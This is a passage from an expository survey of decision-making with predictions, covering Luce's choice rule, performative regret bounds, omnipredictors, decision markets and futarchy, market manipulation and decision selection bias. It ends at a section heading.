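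In a standard model of random choice, which R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, each action has a weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight. One of Luce's axioms, as stated in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), is that the probability of choosing an action from a set equals the probability of first selecting a subset and then choosing the action from it. To satisfy this axiom in a search, the decision-maker has to give each subset the sum of its members' weights. If actions A, B and C have equal weights, the set of B and C has twice the weight of A, so each action still has a probability of 1/3.

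The prediction for a subset doesn't reveal this sum. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B and C with probability 0.25 each, and each action's weight is its probability of success. The decision-maker first chooses between C and the set of A and B. Within that set it would take A two thirds of the time, so the honest prediction for the set is 0.417. The table shows how the final probabilities depend on the weight it gives the set:

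| Weight of the set of A and B | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.417 (the prediction) | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.375 |
| 0.833 (the prediction times two) | 0.513 | 0.256 | 0.231 |
| 0.75 (the sum of the weights) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the sum gives the same probabilities as comparing all three actions at once. When the actions are unequal, multiplying the prediction by the number of actions doesn't fully correct for the split.

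A different smooth rule wouldn't solve this either. When the decision-maker chooses at random within a subset, the honest prediction is the average of the members' distributions, weighted by how likely each member is to be chosen. A rule is path independent if it can treat each subset as a single option with that average distribution and always reach the same overall average, however the decision-maker splits the set. Ahn and colleagues cite proofs from 1980 and 1981 that no continuous rule of this kind is path independent. They prove that Luce's rule satisfies a weaker condition, in which the overall average still lies between the subsets' averages but the weight on each may depend on what the subset contains.

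Equally good actions may not always need equal probabilities. Describing actions in fine detail produces many near-duplicates. If a diner lists one burger and 99 pizzas that differ by one topping, and likes them all equally, comparing them all at once makes pizza 99% likely. Choosing between pizza and a burger first makes pizza 50% likely, which may be closer to what she wants.

Random tests during a search also compound the chance of missing the best action. If the decision-maker keeps the worse half 1% of the time in each of 20 rounds, it takes the best action only 82% of the time. If it instead finishes the search and then tests some other action 1% of the time, it takes the best action 99% of the time.

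### How errors accumulate

So far the predictors have known every probability exactly. Suppose instead that each report can be wrong by up to e. Let v be the success probability of the best action in the current set, and w that of the best action in the half that doesn't contain it. In the worst case, the reports are v − e and w + e. The decision-maker then discards the best action if

w + e > v − e, or equivalently v − w < 2e.

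One round can therefore lose up to 2e. The best action left is then worth w, and the next round can lose up to 2e again, so the loss over k rounds can approach 2ke.

With e = 0.03 and eight actions, the best remaining success probability could fall from 0.50 to just over 0.44, 0.38 and 0.32 after the first, second and third rounds. With e = 0.01 and a million actions, the loss could approach 0.4. Comparing a million separate predictions at once would lose at most 0.02, but someone would have to make and read all of them.

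A decision-maker can compromise by splitting the set into more than two groups per round. Each round still loses at most 2e, because the decision-maker takes the group with the highest report, and there are fewer rounds. For a million actions and e = 0.01:

| Groups per round | Rounds | Predictions from each source | Largest possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 0.12 |
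| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

Ten groups seem much better than two, since reading 20 more predictions cuts the largest possible loss by more than two thirds.

The worst case is also unlikely, because it requires the best actions in the two halves to be almost exactly 2e apart in every round. Suppose the million success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker splits the set at random. Even if errors made the first 14 choices random, 64 actions would remain, and the best of them would have a success probability of about 0.985 on average. Errors in the last six rounds could then lower the success probability by at most 0.12.

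*Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (2015) studies a similar problem, in which a comparison is reliable only if the two values differ by more than some threshold. Here the threshold is 2e. One remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every pair and picks the option with the most wins. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) shows that the winner is always within twice the threshold, or 4e, of the best option, however many options there are. But for a million actions this takes about 500 billion comparisons.

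Randomized methods need far fewer comparisons. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (2023) describes one that very probably finds an option within three thresholds of the best, using a number of comparisons proportional to the number of options. It also describes a later method that improves this to two thresholds. Both still need far more than 20 comparisons for a million actions, because they compare single options and don't rely on a predictor to identify the best action in each half.

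Errors also weaken the shortcut of naming the action in advance. If e = 0.01, the decision-maker might accept any named action within 0.02 of the best, so there can be several fixed points. The predictor that names the action can then influence the choice somewhat. The decision-maker still loses at most 0.02 if the report for the other actions is within 0.01 of the value of the best of them.

Describing actions ever more finely therefore has little benefit. Once the remaining actions differ by less than 2e, the decision-maker can't reliably rank them from the reports and may as well choose one at random. The same threshold shows when to stop halving a continuous set, such as every possible dose of a drug, which halving would never reduce to a single action. A decision-maker with repeated trials can instead divide the set more finely where the results look promising.

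## Learning the best choice over repeated rounds

A decision-maker that searches a set by trial and error doesn't need a predictor. In the last few sections, somebody knew the true probabilities, and the difficulty was getting an honest report of them. In this section, nobody knows them. The decision-maker faces the same choice many times, learns from the results, and bears the loss from each poor choice.

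Cumulative regret measures that price. Let R(x) be the expected loss from taking option x, where the loss can be anything the decision-maker wants to keep low. If it takes option x₁ in the first round, x₂ in the second and so on, its regret after T rounds is

(R(x₁) − R(best)) + (R(x₂) − R(best)) + … + (R(x_T) − R(best)).

This is a running total, unlike the one-off regret that Oesterheld and Conitzer used to compare contracts. A learning method works if the total grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. In the two-action example, a decision-maker that takes B in 10% of rounds forever has a regret of 0.025 per round, which adds up to 25,000 lost successes over a million rounds.

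Repeated retraining can fail in the same way. In the first bank-run example, the newspaper settles on the stable forecast of 1/3 although printing 0 would have a lower Brier loss, so its regret keeps growing by about 0.022 per round. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) look for a method that avoids this failure.

### What one trial reveals

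Statisticians call this kind of learning a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler who pulls one arm learns what that arm pays but nothing about the others. Similarly, a plain bandit algorithm receives only the loss of the option it tried.

A forecaster can learn more from each trial than the loss of the forecast it chose. Suppose the newspaper prints the same forecast about many similar banks and counts how many have runs. It knows the formula for its loss, so it can calculate what any other forecast would have lost on those outcomes. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this performative feedback. The newspaper still doesn't know how the outcomes would have changed if it had printed a different forecast. If forecasts had no influence, one trial with enough data would identify the best forecast, while a plain bandit algorithm would still have to try many.

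The extra information is useful only if the loss depends on the option as well as the outcome. In the two-action example, the loss depends only on success, so recalculating A's results as if they were B's gives the same number, and the decision-maker learns nothing about B.

### Bounding the loss of untried options

Let R(x, x′) be the expected loss of option x′ on the outcomes that option x causes. The decision-maker can estimate this for every x′ after trying only x. To turn it into a statement about R(x′), it has to assume that similar options cause similar outcomes. Let ε be the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift per unit of distance between two options, and L_z the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the outcome. Then

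R(x, x′) − L_z ε × distance ≤ R(x′) ≤ R(x, x′) + L_z ε × distance.

A plain bandit algorithm has to start from R(x) and allow for a second source of change, the direct effect of the option on the loss. If that effect is at most L_θ per unit of distance, its bounds are

R(x) − (L_θ + L_z ε) × distance ≤ R(x′) ≤ R(x) + (L_θ + L_z ε) × distance.

In the bank-run example, the true probability of a run is 0.2 + 0.4p when the newspaper prints p. Suppose the newspaper knows only that this probability never changes by more than 0.4 times the change in the forecast. Suppose also that it prints each forecast long enough to learn the frequency of runs exactly, so there is no sampling noise. For the Brier loss, L_z is 1 and L_θ is 2, so the first pair of bounds widens by 0.4 per unit of distance and the second pair by 2.4.

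It first prints 0, sees runs at 20% of banks and has an average loss of 0.2. On the same outcomes, a forecast of 0.9 would have lost (0.9 − 0.2)² + 0.16 = 0.65. Its influence could reduce this by at most 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, to 0.29, which is still worse than 0.2. The newspaper can therefore rule out 0.9 without ever printing it. The table shows which forecasts each method rules out as the newspaper tries 0 and then 0.5:

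| Forecast printed | Ruled out using performative feedback | Ruled out using the loss alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Everything above 0.8 | Nothing |
| 0.5 | Everything above 0.4 | About 0.48 to 0.52 |

Printing the forecasts 0, 0.25 and 0.36 is enough to prove that no forecast has an expected loss below 0.19, and therefore that forecasting 0 comes within 0.01 of the lowest possible expected loss. Proving this from the losses alone would take more than 30 forecasts.

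### Discarding the poor regions

Real data are noisy, so Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm works in phases, with an error tolerance that starts at 1 and halves each time. In each phase it does the following:

1. Spread test points over the options still in play, so that each option is within the tolerance divided by L_z ε of some test point.
2. Pick a test point at random and try it for enough rounds to estimate R(x, x′) to within the tolerance for every x′. Each halving of the tolerance takes about four times as many rounds.
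3. Discard every option whose lower bound is above the lowest upper bound by more than twice the tolerance.
4. Drop any test point that has no surviving options near it, and go back to step 2 until none are left.

With high probability, the algorithm never discards the best option, and every option that survives a phase is worse than the best by at most eight times that phase's tolerance. The grid therefore becomes fine only where the options are good. The algorithm sometimes tries a test point it has already ruled out, because the results still provide information about neighbouring points.

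### The regret bound

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (L_z ε)^(d/(d+2)).

The first term comes from sampling noise, and it remains even if the choice has no influence on outcomes. The second comes from having to learn how outcomes respond to the choice. Both terms shrink if the decision-maker sees more outcomes per round, and grow with the Rademacher complexity of the loss, which measures how easily the available options could fit pure noise.

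The shape of the set enters through d, the zooming dimension. Roughly, covering the options within s of the best takes a number of test points, spaced s apart, that grows like (1/s)^d. Suppose the options are points in a plane:

- If the loss rises in proportion to the distance from the best option, a handful of test points is enough at any spacing, and d = 0.
- If it rises with the square of the distance, as at the bottom of a smooth bowl, d = 1.
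- If a whole region is almost equally good, d = 2.

For a smooth bowl in more dimensions, d is about half the number of dimensions. The table takes L_z ε = 1 and again ignores constants and logarithms:

| d | Second term | Second term per round after a million rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | T^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| 2 | T^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| 10 | T^(11/12) | 0.32 |

A predictive model with 20 adjustable parameters could easily have d = 10. The guarantee is then an average regret of at most 0.32 after a million rounds, which is weak when losses range from 0 to 1.

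The usual bound for a plain bandit algorithm has the same form as the second term, with L_θ + L_z ε in place of L_z ε and a zooming dimension at least as large. The difference matters most when influence is weak, because as ε approaches zero, the new bound falls to √T while the plain bound keeps its exponent. Jagadeesan and colleagues also define a sequential zooming dimension, which leaves out test points that earlier trials in the same phase make unnecessary. In their small constructed example with three plausible options, this lowers d from at least 0.39 to at most 0.23. The plain algorithm can have the better bound if the Rademacher complexity is very high.

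Knowing the form of the influence helps much more. Suppose loan applicants respond to a scoring formula by changing their features in proportion to its weights. The decision-maker then only has to learn the constants of proportionality. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that regret then grows like √T times a factor polynomial in the number of parameters, no matter how irregular the loss is.

### Later improvements

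The 2022 algorithm needs to know ε, which in practice nobody knows in advance. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions*, also object that it is slow, because each trial requires new bounds for every surviving option. Their method instead searches a tree of ever smaller regions, and doesn't need to know ε or the Rademacher complexity. With exact feedback, its final choice is within about L_z ε × T^(−1/d) of the best after T trials, and the gap shrinks almost exponentially when d = 0. The method beat the 2022 algorithm in their experiments. However, these bounds cover only the final choice, so a method can meet them and still make many bad choices during the search.

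*Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the problem in terms of the distribution that each choice causes. Under fairly mild conditions, this turns an irregular loss into a convex one, so every local minimum is a global one. The paper's regret bound grows more slowly than the number of samples and only polynomially with the number of parameters, so it avoids the worst cases in the table above.

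All these results assume that the same choice always causes the same distribution. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let part of the distribution drift for outside reasons, and measure regret against the best option in each round. The bound depends on the path length, the total distance that the best option moves. If the expected loss is convex and the model has n parameters, the regret is at most of order

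n√T × (1 + path length)

for a decision-maker that can try two options per round, for example on two halves of a population. With one option per round, it is √n × T^(3/4) × (1 + path length). With one parameter and a million rounds, the better bound says nothing useful once the path length reaches about 1,000, an average movement of 0.001 per round. Lee and Zrnic leave open whether any method could do better.

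Outside influences can also make learning easier. In Lee and Zrnic's simulations, based on credit card data, part of the population ignored the model. When this group's characteristics stayed the same from round to round, the larger the group remained over time, the less regret retraining had relative to the stable predictions. When its characteristics changed at random every round, a larger group increased the regret.

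### One predictor for many objectives

A regret bound applies to one loss, so a decision-maker whose loss changes has to start again. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) shows how to avoid this when decisions affect people's outcomes but not their features or who is in the population. Each person has features x and receives a decision a, and the outcome is 1 with probability p*(x, a).

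A school's early warning system fits this setting fairly well, since a warning can change whether a pupil graduates but not last year's test scores. Loan scoring doesn't fit when applicants change their features to get a better score. A navigation service doesn't fit either, because each driver's travel time depends on where the service sends the other drivers.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of pupil and two kinds of help. A pupil graduates with probability 0.7 with the help that suits them and 0.3 with the other kind. These four probabilities are enough to choose the best help for any objective, even making pupils fail. A school that wants as many graduates as possible gives each pupil the suitable help. If the school counts the extra expense of one kind of help as equal to half a graduation, it should give everyone the cheaper kind, since suitable help raises the probability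 of graduating by only 0.4.

In practice, p* may be too complicated to learn, and a simple approximation can miss the decision's effect entirely. A logistic regression that adds separate effects for the kind of pupil and the kind of help would estimate both effects as zero here and predict 0.5 for everyone. Kim and Perdomo therefore set a weaker goal than learning p*. A performative omnipredictor is a single function p̃(x, a) such that, for every objective in a collection, choosing the decision that looks best according to p̃ does almost as well as the best rule in some reference class.

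It's enough for p̃ to pass two kinds of test, each to within ε (now an error tolerance):

- For every objective and every reference rule, p̃ gives the right average loss from using that rule.
- For every objective, p̃ gives the right average loss from using the rule that p̃ itself recommends.

The recommended rule's true loss is at most ε above its predicted loss. Its predicted loss is no higher than that of any reference rule, because it was chosen to minimize predicted loss under p̃. Each reference rule's predicted loss is at most ε above its true loss. The recommended rule's true loss is therefore at most 2ε above that of the best reference rule.

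The algorithm finds such a function by repeatedly looking for a failed test and correcting p̃ where it failed. It needs at most on the order of 1/ε² corrections. The size of the resulting function depends on how complicated the objectives and the reference rules are, but not on how complicated p* is. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives and rules.

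The data must come from a trial that assigns decisions at random. The decision-maker then doesn't have to try out each rule separately, but some people get unsuitable decisions during the trial. Ordinary records are harder to use because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, they may not be enough to identify the effect of the prediction. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) lists learning an omnipredictor while making real decisions as future work.

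### Learning through a decision market

The information needed for a good decision may also be spread across several self-interested parties who don't want to share their data. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated learning agents in this situation. (A contextual bandit problem is one where some information arrives before each choice.)

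A decision-maker chooses between two urns and wants to pick a good one. Two thirds of the balls in a good urn are red, compared with one third in a bad urn. Each agent privately sees the colour of one ball. The agents then take turns revising a public pair of probabilities, one for each urn. The decision-maker picks the urn with the higher final probability 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. The decision-maker then pays each agent the amount by which its revision improved the log score for the chosen urn, divided by the probability of choosing that urn. The agents don't know the theory and adjust their reporting only to raise their scores.

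With 3, 5, 9 or 15 agents, the final reports came close to the correct probabilities, and the decisions were about as good as those of a single agent that saw every ball. The single agent needed more training as the number of balls grew, but the group did not.

Wang and Pfeiffer then had the decision-maker always pick the urn with the higher probability. A single agent often still learned to report honestly, but sometimes it learned to understate one urn's probability. Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.5 for urn 1 and 0.7 for urn 2, and the agent sees a red ball from urn 1, which raises that urn's probability to 2/3. If the agent reports honestly, the decision-maker picks urn 2, and the agent earns zero because it has no new information about that urn. If it instead reports 0.6 for urn 2, the decision-maker picks urn 1 and the agent expects to earn about 0.057. The agents did not learn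 to understate urn 2 after seeing a blue ball. They would have had to report less than 1/3 for urn 2 to get urn 1 picked, and smaller lies on the way there only lose money.

With three agents, the first one learned to exaggerate both urns and took most of the reward. One reason exaggerating can help is that the decision-maker tests an urn only if later reports favour it. Suppose each urn has a 0.5 probability of being good, and a later agent will see a ball from urn 1. If the decision-maker picks urn 1 only when that ball is red, then urn 1 is good two thirds of the time when it is picked. The first agent's report on urn 1 counts only in those cases, so it does best by reporting 2/3, although it believes the probability is 0.5. The later agents mostly corrected the exaggeration, so the final reports and the decisions were about as good as with random choice.

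Picking the worse urn 10% of the time makes regret grow without end. The decision-maker could instead test less often over time. In the two-action example, if the probability of testing B in round t is t^(−1/3), regret after a million rounds is about 3,750 instead of 25,000. By then, however, a test of B multiplies the score by 100.

### When the predictor is strategic

Jagadeesan and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, because the decision-maker uses only outcomes it has observed itself. The bound holds even when people respond strategically to each choice, as the loan applicants do, provided their response depends only on the current choice. It fails if people change their behavior to influence what the decision-maker learns, or if a self-interested predictor supplies the estimates.

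Kim and Perdomo's guarantee is more robust, since their proof doesn't depend on where p̃ came from. A decision-maker could use its own trial data to run the two kinds of test on a function supplied by an adviser with any motive. If the function passes, the decisions are near-best for all the objectives tested. The adviser could still mislead the decision-maker about anything the tests don't cover.

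Other research studies experts who want influence. The decision-maker weights each expert by past accuracy, and the experts report whatever will raise their weight. Standard methods don't make honesty optimal, even with a proper score. According to *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), a simple remedy is to change the weights linearly with the score, because the report with the best expected score then also has the highest expected weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) combines honesty with slow-growing regret for experts who think only one round ahead. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends this to experts who plan ahead. When the decision-maker sees only the report of the one expert it selects each round, regret with N experts over T rounds grows at most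 like T^(2/3) × N^(1/3) × log T.

In this research, the experts forecast events that the decision-maker doesn't affect, such as sports results or elections. An expert gains by looking accurate but can't make the event easier to predict. The regret bounds therefore don't apply to a predictor that can influence which action is chosen.

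## Markets that advise on decisions

The agents that chose between urns in the last section were trading in a simple decision market, where the predictors are traders and the prices serve as predictions. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traces the idea to an article he published in 1999. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. The decision-maker opens a separate market for each action. A contract in the market for action A pays 1 if A succeeds and nothing if A fails.
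2. People trade until a closing time. The final price in each market is the predicted probability of success.
3. The decision-maker takes the action with the highest price.
4. It cancels all trades in the other markets and refunds the money.

Hanson calls the idea "futarchy" when a government uses it. Voters would still choose the measure of success, such as national welfare, and the markets would determine which policies the government adopts.

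A conditional price can also be calculated from the prices of two ordinary contracts. Hanson's example, in the 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, is whether moving troops would lead to war. Suppose a contract that pays 1 if the troops move costs 0.30, and one that pays 1 if they move and war follows costs 0.06. Traders then put the chance of war if the troops move at 0.06/0.30, or 0.2.

Narrow questions attract few traders, and if everyone knows that only one person has information, nobody will want to trade with her. Hanson's remedy is a subsidised market maker, a program that always offers to trade and moves the price with each trade. In effect, it pays each trader the amount by which the trade improved the price's score. These payments add up to the final score minus the opening score, so the cost doesn't grow with the number of traders. With the log score and an opening price of 0.5,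 the cost is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

### Exaggerating the worse action

Othman and Sandholm showed that a subsidised decision market can lead to the wrong action even when every trader knows the truth. In their example, action X succeeds with probability 0.8 and action Y with probability 0.75. The market maker's price for each action equals the number of shares it has sold so far, and the current prices are 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y.

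An honest trader would raise the price of Y to 0.75. The decision-maker would then take X and cancel the trade, so the trader would earn nothing. If the trader instead raises the price of Y to just above 0.8, the decision-maker takes Y. To do this, the trader buys 0.6 shares at an average price of 0.5, for a total of 0.30. The shares have an expected value of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the expected gain is 0.15.

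Later traders who know the truth have no reason to correct the price. If one sells Y down to 0.75, the decision-maker takes X and cancels the sale. If one instead buys X until its price is above Y's, the decision-maker takes X, but the trader has paid slightly more than 0.8 for shares worth 0.8.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no market maker of this kind is immune to manipulation under the max rule. Suppose Y is only slightly worse than X but its price is far too low. A trader who raises that price to Y's true value earns a definite profit. Raising it a little further, past the price of X, makes the max rule choose Y and costs the trader almost nothing, because the two actions are almost equally good.

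The market maker can still limit how much worse the chosen action is than the best one. Suppose it has sold pⁿ shares by the time the price reaches p. A trader who pushes a price from zero to x then pays an average of x × n/(n + 1) per share, and profits only if the action's true probability of success is higher than that average. The best action can therefore be at most 1 + 1/n times as likely to succeed as the one taken. In the example above, n is 1, so the limit is a factor of 2. With n = 9, it is about 1.11.

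If the number of shares grows like e^(p/k) instead, the best action is better than the chosen one by less than k. The logarithmic market maker, the most common type, has no such limit on the ratio, because it sells so many shares at prices near zero. If the best action succeeds with probability 0.5, a trader can profit by promoting one that succeeds with probability 0.1, provided its price starts below about 0.001.

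The tighter limits reduce the reward for information. With n = 9, a trader who raises a price from zero to a true probability of 0.5 expects to gain 0.0001, compared with 0.125 when n = 1. Larger payments would make up for this, but the decision-maker would then pay about a thousand times as much for the same service when the true probability is 1.

### What the subsidy changes

The zero-sum score prevents this kind of manipulation because the predictors can only win money from each other. A subsidy adds money from outside, and the amount depends on how wrong the opening price was for the action taken. In the example, the traders as a group cannot earn anything if the decision-maker takes X, whose price was already right, but can earn about 0.15 if it takes Y. Without the subsidy, someone would have to sell Y to the manipulator for less than it was worth, and no informed trader would do that.

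A decision market also has only one price for each action, so a trader who corrects a rival's exaggerated prediction changes the decision and loses the reward for the correction. Under the optimistic rule, an honest predictor could contradict the exaggeration and still collect a reward, because the decision-maker would take the action with the exaggerated prediction anyway.

Manipulation that understates the better action's chances is less durable. Suppose Chen and colleagues' manager always hires the developer with the higher predicted chance of finishing on time. The prices are 0.6 for developer A and 0.8 for B, and a trader knows that the true chances are 0.7 and 0.8. The trader can raise A to 0.7 and push B below 0.7, so that the manager hires A and the trader gets paid for making A's price more accurate. But the next informed trader can buy B back up to 0.8 and profit when the manager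 hires B. The manipulation therefore works only if the trader trades last or nobody else can afford to oppose the trade.

### Markets with random choice

Chen and colleagues designed their method for markets like these. The decision-maker chooses at random, and each payment is divided by the probability of the action taken. In the example with X and Y, an honest trader would now expect a reward for correcting the price of Y, even though the decision-maker would usually take X.

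The need for full support has a few exceptions with a single predictor, but Chen and colleagues prove that it has none in a market, because a trader's report alone doesn't determine which actions the decision-maker might take. If the decision-maker will never take an action given the final prices, two traders who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can give both of them a strict incentive to report their own beliefs.

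Rare tests again raise the decision-maker's worst-case loss. With the log score, opening prices of 0.5 and a minimum probability of 1% for each action, the decision-maker could lose up to 69, compared with 0.69 in an ordinary prediction market. The incentive to be honest also covers only one trade at a time, so someone who trades repeatedly might first mislead the other traders and later profit from their mistakes, as in an ordinary prediction market.

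A practical drawback of the scoring version is that traders who worsen a price owe money afterwards, and may owe a hundred times the usual amount. Wang and Pfeiffer show how to run the same market with securities that traders pay for in advance. If the decision-maker takes an action with probability φ, each security on that action pays 1/φ if the action is taken and the stated outcome occurs. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the trader gets no refund. They prove that 1/φ is the payout that gives every trade the same expected payoff as in the scoring version.

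The actual payoffs differ a good deal. Suppose the decision-maker takes B only 1% of the time, B succeeds with probability 0.25, and a trader buys one security on B's success at a price of 0.25. (The trade is small enough not to move the price.)

| What happens | Probability | Scoring version | Securities version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The decision-maker takes A | 99% | 0 | −0.25 |
| It takes B, and B fails | 0.75% | −25 | −0.25 |
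| It takes B, and B succeeds | 0.25% | 75 | 99.75 |

Both columns average zero. With securities, the trader cannot lose more than the purchase price, but the decision-maker must be ready to pay out more when a rarely taken action succeeds.

### Do people manipulate these markets?

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested this with paid participants from an online labour market. A computer played the decision-maker, whose goal was to draw a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black. The participants knew the numbers and traded on both urns for eight rounds, using a logarithmic market maker.

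The design made opportunities for manipulation easy to notice. Participants had to pass a test on the rules, which nearly half the applicants failed, and the screen displayed the expected payout in each market. On average, manipulation paid five times as much as honesty.

In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone under one of four decision rules:

| Decision rule | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer chose the worse urn |
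| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw from both urns | 17.4% | Not applicable |
| Choose by a coin toss | 18.9% | 50% |
| Favour the higher price, with some randomness | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always choose the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Participants manipulated prices when it paid, but most of the wrong prices would have occurred anyway. Random choice did far more damage than manipulation, partly because the rule tested was very random and the design omitted the larger payments for unlikely choices that Chen and colleagues' theory requires. The experiment is therefore evidence against adding randomness alone, not against strictly proper decision markets.

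The second experiment put 186 people in pairs and compared the coin toss with always choosing the option with the higher price. Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation and concluded that a second trader eliminates it, but the data are too noisy to support that conclusion. In rounds where manipulation could pay, following the prices changed the combined pricing error by an estimated −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.0. This result cannot rule out an increase of about 7.8 points, which the same comparison had shown in the first experiment.

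The manipulators in the first experiment also lowered the price of the better urn, and a second trader can profit by raising it again. Othman and Sandholm's manipulation instead raises the price of the worse action, and a second trader gains nothing by lowering it.

Traders also need money to correct a false price. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, described an extreme case with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market. An agent can take $5 or $10 and uses the simulated market to predict how well it would do with each. One trader holds most of the market's wealth and bets that taking the $10 would be worth nothing. The agent therefore takes the $5, which voids the bets about the $10. The trader loses nothing, so this can happen every time.

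Garrabrant considered making the agent try each option with a small probability, which would expose the false price. But the agent would then sometimes take bad actions. An action taken as an experiment can also have different effects from the same action taken deliberately, for example if someone else rewards the agent based on what they predict it will do.

Some traders may want to push the price because they care about the decision itself. In Hanson's 2002 model, this desire has no effect if the other traders know how strong it is, because they allow for it. A hidden desire makes prices less accurate, but it also attracts traders who hope to profit from the manipulator's losses. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of a play-money forecasting site, rejects Hanson's confidence. Manipulators should lose money in the market, but they may have other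 income, and the losses could take a long time to drive them out.

### What a decision reveals

Conditional prices can mislead a decision-maker even if nobody manipulates them. A conditional price predicts what will happen if the decision-maker takes an action, so it also reflects whatever the decision would reveal about the situation. Hanson calls the resulting error decision selection bias.

Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog, illustrates it with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. In a simplified version, traders know that two situations are equally likely, but only the board knows which one is real:

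| | Share price if she stays | Share price if she goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situation 1 | 100 | 90 |
| Situation 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 70 | 75 |

The board will keep her in situation 1 and dismiss her in situation 2. Traders therefore price the shares at 100 if she stays and 60 if she goes. Both prices are correct forecasts, but they make it look as if dismissing her would lower the value of each share by 40. Given what the traders know, dismissing her would raise it by 5 on average.

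Hanson presents his example as a worst case. He drew many other distributions and found that the conditional prices usually still favoured the right action. If the board committed to following the market and ignoring its private information, the decision would reveal nothing and the prices would be 70 and 75. But the company would then lose the benefit of what the board knows, unless board members also traded.

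A political example from July 2026 shows how hard it is to separate these effects. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) used ordinary prediction markets to estimate how Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, was affecting his party's chances of winning. The estimate relies on how two prices move together. For example, if the probability that he drops out rises by 20 points and the party's chance of winning rises by 2, the implied benefit of replacing him is 10 points. Marginal Revolution found an effect of roughly that size.

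The calculation assumes that the news affected the party's prospects only by changing the chance that Platner would leave. Separate markets conditional on his staying and on his leaving would avoid this assumption, as Marginal Revolution points out, but they would still be open to selection bias. If he were more likely to leave after bad private polls, the price conditional on his staying would overstate how well he would do if he stayed regardless of the polls.

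### The two-coin market

In 2025 a blogger who writes as Dynomight argued that the natural remedy, basing the decision on the prices, also fails, and called the problem futarchy's fundamental flaw. The argument uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The decision-maker wants heads and will flip whichever coin has the higher price.

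Coin A is the slightly better choice, but a trader should pay more for a contract on coin B. If other people discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the decision-maker will flip it, and the contract will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, the decision-maker won't flip it, and the trader will get a refund.

Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this market with play money and announced that he would reveal the truth about B 24 hours before the market closed. Traders pushed B to about 90%, as Dynomight had predicted. That price is a reasonable conditional forecast. Even if the decision-maker flipped the wrong coin 10% of the time after the reveal, B would land heads about 93% of the times it was flipped.

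In Bailey's market the high price did no harm, because the truth came out before the decision. Dynomight therefore proposed a version with uncertain timing. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that someone reveals the truth about B. The close is then as likely as not to come first. If the decision-maker flips B whenever that happens, B's price before the reveal should be

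0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74.

This is above 0.60, so a decision-maker who has to choose before the reveal flips the worse coin. Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But the decision-maker would still reject coin A if it landed heads 73% of the time, and the mistake would then lower the chance by 14 points.

Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in both versions, but replies that the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set prices and before the decision-maker acts. Market designers can avoid this by announcing the decision time in advance, using prices from just before it, and letting insiders trade. If the right time to decide is uncertain, he suggests opening a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options. A contract on flipping coin B today would then be worth 0.59.

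Other traders are also a source of new information, which creates a difficulty. Suppose you think a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, and the decision-maker will flip it only if the final price is above 0.5. A final price above 0.5 would suggest that others know something you don't, so the contract is worth more than 0.4 to you. One answer is that this reasoning fails for whoever pushes the price above 0.5, because that trader's own bid causes the flip, so the flip isn't evidence of what anyone else knows. This supports Hanson's advice to look only at prices just before the decision, but it also gives traders a reason to wait until the last moment to trade.

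The newsletter's reply to Dynomight is that every system of government fails in some contrived case. It compares the coins to gerrymandering, which can give a minority party most of the seats in a legislature but is not usually considered a reason to abandon elections. The comparison seems fair for the coins, since real policies rarely have publicly known odds and a scheduled reveal. It is less reassuring about cases like the chief executive, where the failure requires only that the decision-maker know more than the traders.

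### Randomising against selection

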